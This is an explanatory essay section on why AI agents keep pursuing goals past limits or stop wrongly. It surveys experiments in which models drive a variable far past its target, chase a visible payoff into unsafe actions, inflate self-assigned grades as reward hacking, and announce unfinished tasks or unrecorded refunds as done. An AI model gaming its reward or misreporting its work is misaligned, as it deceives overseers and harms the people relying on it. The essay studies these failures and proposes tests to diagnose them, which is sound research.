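Some agents stop at the right point for a while but later fail to. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a task much like running a thermostat. Each model had to keep a number close to a target while the number drifted up and down at random. At each step, the model saw the current value, its past moves and its rewards in text, and it could add to the number. Each model did ten runs of every version of the task, and each run lasted 100 steps.

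Both models largely succeeded when they had one number to manage. When they had two, each with a target of 100, they often managed both well for many steps and then began to push one ever higher. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers near their targets for about 40 steps. It then added to the second number at almost every step, although that number was already too high, and by step 96 the number was 232 above its target.

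In another run the amounts themselves grew. By step 99 the model was adding 325 at a time, and the number stood 10,984 above its target. The task gives one point for every unit added, but when a number is more than 10 away from its target, the task also deducts ten points for every unit of the whole distance. The model therefore gained 325 points on that step and lost nearly 110,000. Its best option was to add nothing and wait for the random changes, which were downward on average, to bring the number back. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the models waited successfully when there was only one number.

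Unlike the key-collecting policy, which had no limit from the beginning, these models succeeded at first, so they probably didn't misunderstand the instructions. One possible explanation is that a language model tends to continue whatever pattern it sees, and a column of its own past moves gradually influences it more than the target does. If the last few moves were 20, 25 and 30, 35 is a natural next entry. Another is that when the task becomes confusing, the model falls back on assuming that more reward is better. It might also be attending to the points for adding and ignoring the penalties.

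Choosing well requires only the current values, so the experimenters could test the first explanation, that the model is continuing a pattern, by stopping a run after the number has begun to climb. They would then give a fresh copy of the model the same values without the list of earlier moves. If the copy waits for the number to fall, the original must have been continuing a pattern. If the copy keeps adding, the target has lost its influence or never had much in that situation. To test whether the model keeps adding because it earns points for doing so, they could remove those points and leave the penalties.

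The study is fairly weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose runs that illustrate the failures, did not report how often each occurred, and tested two small models from 2024. It does show that an agent can apply a limit correctly at step 10 and ignore it at step 90, so a short test of whether an agent stops may end before the failure appears.

### A payoff in view

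An agent may also abandon finished or satisfactory work because it sees a cue that signals a reward. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained language models in an artificial setting called MoneyWorld, where the models could see a display of their own earnings, as a company's agent might see a balance or a sales target. The models learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the task, including in subjects that the training had not covered. When the researchers changed the display so that a different action paid, the models switched to that action. Models trained without a display remained honest.

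The display could also override safe behaviour. One model, trained only on harmless tasks about money, always chose the safe action when there was no display. It switched to an unsafe action when the display showed a payoff for it, and switched back when the researchers hid the display. Che and Wu found the same effect in models of different sizes and families, and call it an addiction.

The word suggests a craving, but at least two explanations fit the experiment. The models may have a goal of earning as much as possible and use the display to find out how, or they may have learned a rule to choose whatever has the largest number beside it. Either would make a model follow the payoff when it moves and behave well when no payoff is displayed. A display showing that the account is full and that no further payment will count could distinguish these explanations. A model that has the goal of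 earning should then return to the task, whereas one that follows the largest number should still choose the action beside it.

This matters for the proposal to satiate a model's drive for score. If the drive depends on what the model can see, an assurance at the top of the prompt may have less influence than a dashboard further down that appears to offer more. Removing every dashboard might not be enough, because models can guess the missing information. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason about what their grader will reward without special prompting. Its evidence includes the *system cards* (the testing reports that developers publish with their models) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A model may also act on such a guess without writing it down.

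### When the goal changes the belief

A goal can also make an agent stop too soon, by affecting what it believes. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an extremely capable agent with a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses that it can program to show it anything. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to show itself the signal it treats as reward, and that an agent whose goal is to make a certain observation would use it too. They argued that a knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it could learn nothing from observations it had programmed itself.

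A cup robot could build a crude delusion box by taping a photograph of a cup on a table in front of its camera. If its goal is for the camera to show a cup on a table, the photograph satisfies the goal, and the robot need not have any false beliefs. If its goal is instead for the cup to be on the table, that goal gives it no reason to tape up the photograph, because it expects the cup to stay on the floor either way. The robot will feel confident that the cup is on the table once the photograph is up, but it has to choose with the beliefs it has now.

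Byrnes argues that an AI that cared about human flourishing would not choose to deceive itself into thinking that people were flourishing. Suppose you love the moon and a villain threatens to blow it up. You would not solve the problem by making yourself believe that "the moon" is a circle of white paper taped to your ceiling. You judge that plan by what you value now, and you can see that it would leave the real moon unprotected.

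One reader replied that people fail at this all the time. Someone who values harmony among friends may avoid every argument, even though this makes their conflicts harder to resolve. Once they count the absence of arguments as harmony, they will judge any correction by that mistaken standard and reject it because it seems to offer less harmony. Byrnes did not accept all the reader's examples, since some of those people may simply want something else. But he granted that people do make choices that fail to serve what they want, and that the kind of AI he was describing could too.

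Both seem to be right. The argument about the moon applies to an agent that considers deceiving itself as a plan and foresees the result. It doesn't rule out a bias the agent never considers. For example, the people who were more likely to see a face when a face would earn them money had not decided to see one.

Training can also favour models overrating their own work, even if they don't plan to. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models on a task under three conditions. ("Wireheading" means taking control of one's own reward signal.) In the first, the model graded its own answers between 0 and 1, and that grade was its reward. In the second, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an independent measure of its answers. In the third, it did the task without grading itself.

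In the first condition, the model has an incentive to inflate its grades. If honest grades would average 0.2, always giving itself 1 adds 0.8 to its reward each round, regardless of the quality of its answers. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05. Without self-grading, both were about 0.20.

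Control over the reward explains only part of the exaggeration. On summaries, the gap between grade and quality was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. The model was therefore overconfident even without control over the reward, and making the grade the reward added roughly 0.37. The exaggeration was smaller on tasks with clearer right answers. When the model judged whether film reviews were positive, the gap was about 0.20 with the grade as the reward. The other model, Mistral 7B, also overrated itself when its grade was the reward, but still got 75% of its sums right.

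These results don't show that a goal changed a belief, because a model can learn to write a grade of "1" without coming to think its summary is good. Once the reward no longer depended on the summary, training had no way to improve it, so the poor quality of the summaries doesn't mean that the model stopped trying because it felt satisfied. Africa and Ting worry that more capable models might also exaggerate when the grade isn't their reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy them.

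The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that could relieve their own needs are easy to misread in a similar way. Each agent had three needs that started at 0.5, and its drive was the sum of their squares, initially 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent received extra reward equal to the fall in its drive. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel, so the total extra reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, which can't exceed 0.75. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Agents learned to solve it in 2 of 80 training runs when they had a button that reset their needs, compared with 71 of 80 without the button.

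The quick reward from the button probably kept the agents that failed from learning about the larger reward for solving the task, rather than leaving them satisfied. The best policy presses the button once or twice and then solves the task, for a total reward of at least 1.46 in every layout checked, so an agent that understood its rewards would have carried on. The agents that failed also kept choosing among their actions almost at random, which a satisfied agent would not do.

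When an agent reports unfinished work as done, it may simply not have checked, rather than been led by its desire to finish into believing that it had. *HarnessBank* found that agents regularly ended a task without verifying the result, and that requiring a check before they finished fixed the problem. If the agents' goals had been distorting their judgement, they would probably have distorted the check too, since the same model carried it out. The announcements of refunds that no database recorded may have the same cause, since such claims were rare where the customer could check the result.

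### Why some persistence is worth having

The psychologists Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people benefit from being reluctant to give up goals, which bears on whether designers should respond to all this by building agents that give them up readily. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner can stop thinking about other recipes and ask a housemate to buy the pasta. The decision also helps them resist the smell of takeaway on the way home. A definite goal also provides motivation when the real benefits are too distant or abstract to act on, as when someone is learning the violin.

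People become attached to goals quickly. In one study, adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to keep their choice after learning this, although they had not yet put anything into it. In another study, people pursuing a goal paid less and less attention to whether the alternatives had improved, but they still noticed when their own goal lost value. This is a reasonable way to divide attention, because it helps people resist temptations while still noticing when their goal is failing.

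This case for stubbornness gives no reason to continue once a goal is met. People can be very stubborn until they succeed and then let go at once. Holton and colleagues mention a child who works for half an hour on a tower of blocks and knocks it over as soon as the last one is in place. In their example of a football match, though, people can keep acting after their original goal is satisfied. They may play for the exercise and the company, but once the game has started they want to win. By half-time they may have had all the exercise they wanted, and they play on anyway because of the goal of winning, which they took on in order to pursue their original goal.

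Some ways of producing useful persistence could make it harder to stop. In *Building agency* (Aenugu, 2027), people played board-like games in which they could choose and change long-term goals, and they kept their goals longer than was good for their results. Aenugu explains this by *goal momentum*, which depends on how much progress someone has made and how fast they are making it, and is a convenient estimate of how soon a goal will be complete. If we treat momentum as progress multiplied by speed, a person who completes one step a minute has a momentum of 2 after two steps and 9 after nine. The pull is therefore strongest just before the end, and an agent driven by momentum would need a separate signal that the last step was done.

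Reinforcement learning has a standard way to combine persistence with stopping. An *option* specifies the situations in which a routine can start, the policy to follow while it runs, and the situations in which it ends. A robot running a "put the cup on the table" option could ignore every distraction on its way across the room. If a child puts the cup on the table first, the robot will stop if the option ends whenever the cup is there, but it will keep going, like the goose, if the option ends only when the arm has completed a placing movement.

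### Telling the causes apart

| Pattern | Cause | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a cue | A sight or phrase starts the action, and no goal controls it | Keep the cue but remove the payoff: the action continues for a while |
| A means become an end | In training, the means was always useful | Offer more of the now useless item by an unfamiliar route: the agent makes an effort to get it |
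| No signal to stop | The belief that the job is done does not reach whatever selects actions | The agent bets heavily that the job is done, but pays more to continue than its doubt could justify |
| A limit that lapses | The agent's own past moves, or a general pull towards more, displace the target | Restart from the same state without the record of moves: if the agent now respects the limit, the record was to blame |
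| A payoff in view | Training rewarded following a visible payoff | Attach the payoff to another action, then hide it: the behaviour follows, then returns to the task |
| Stopping too soon | A stake in success distorts the agent's judgement | Compare its verdict with that of a copy with nothing to gain |
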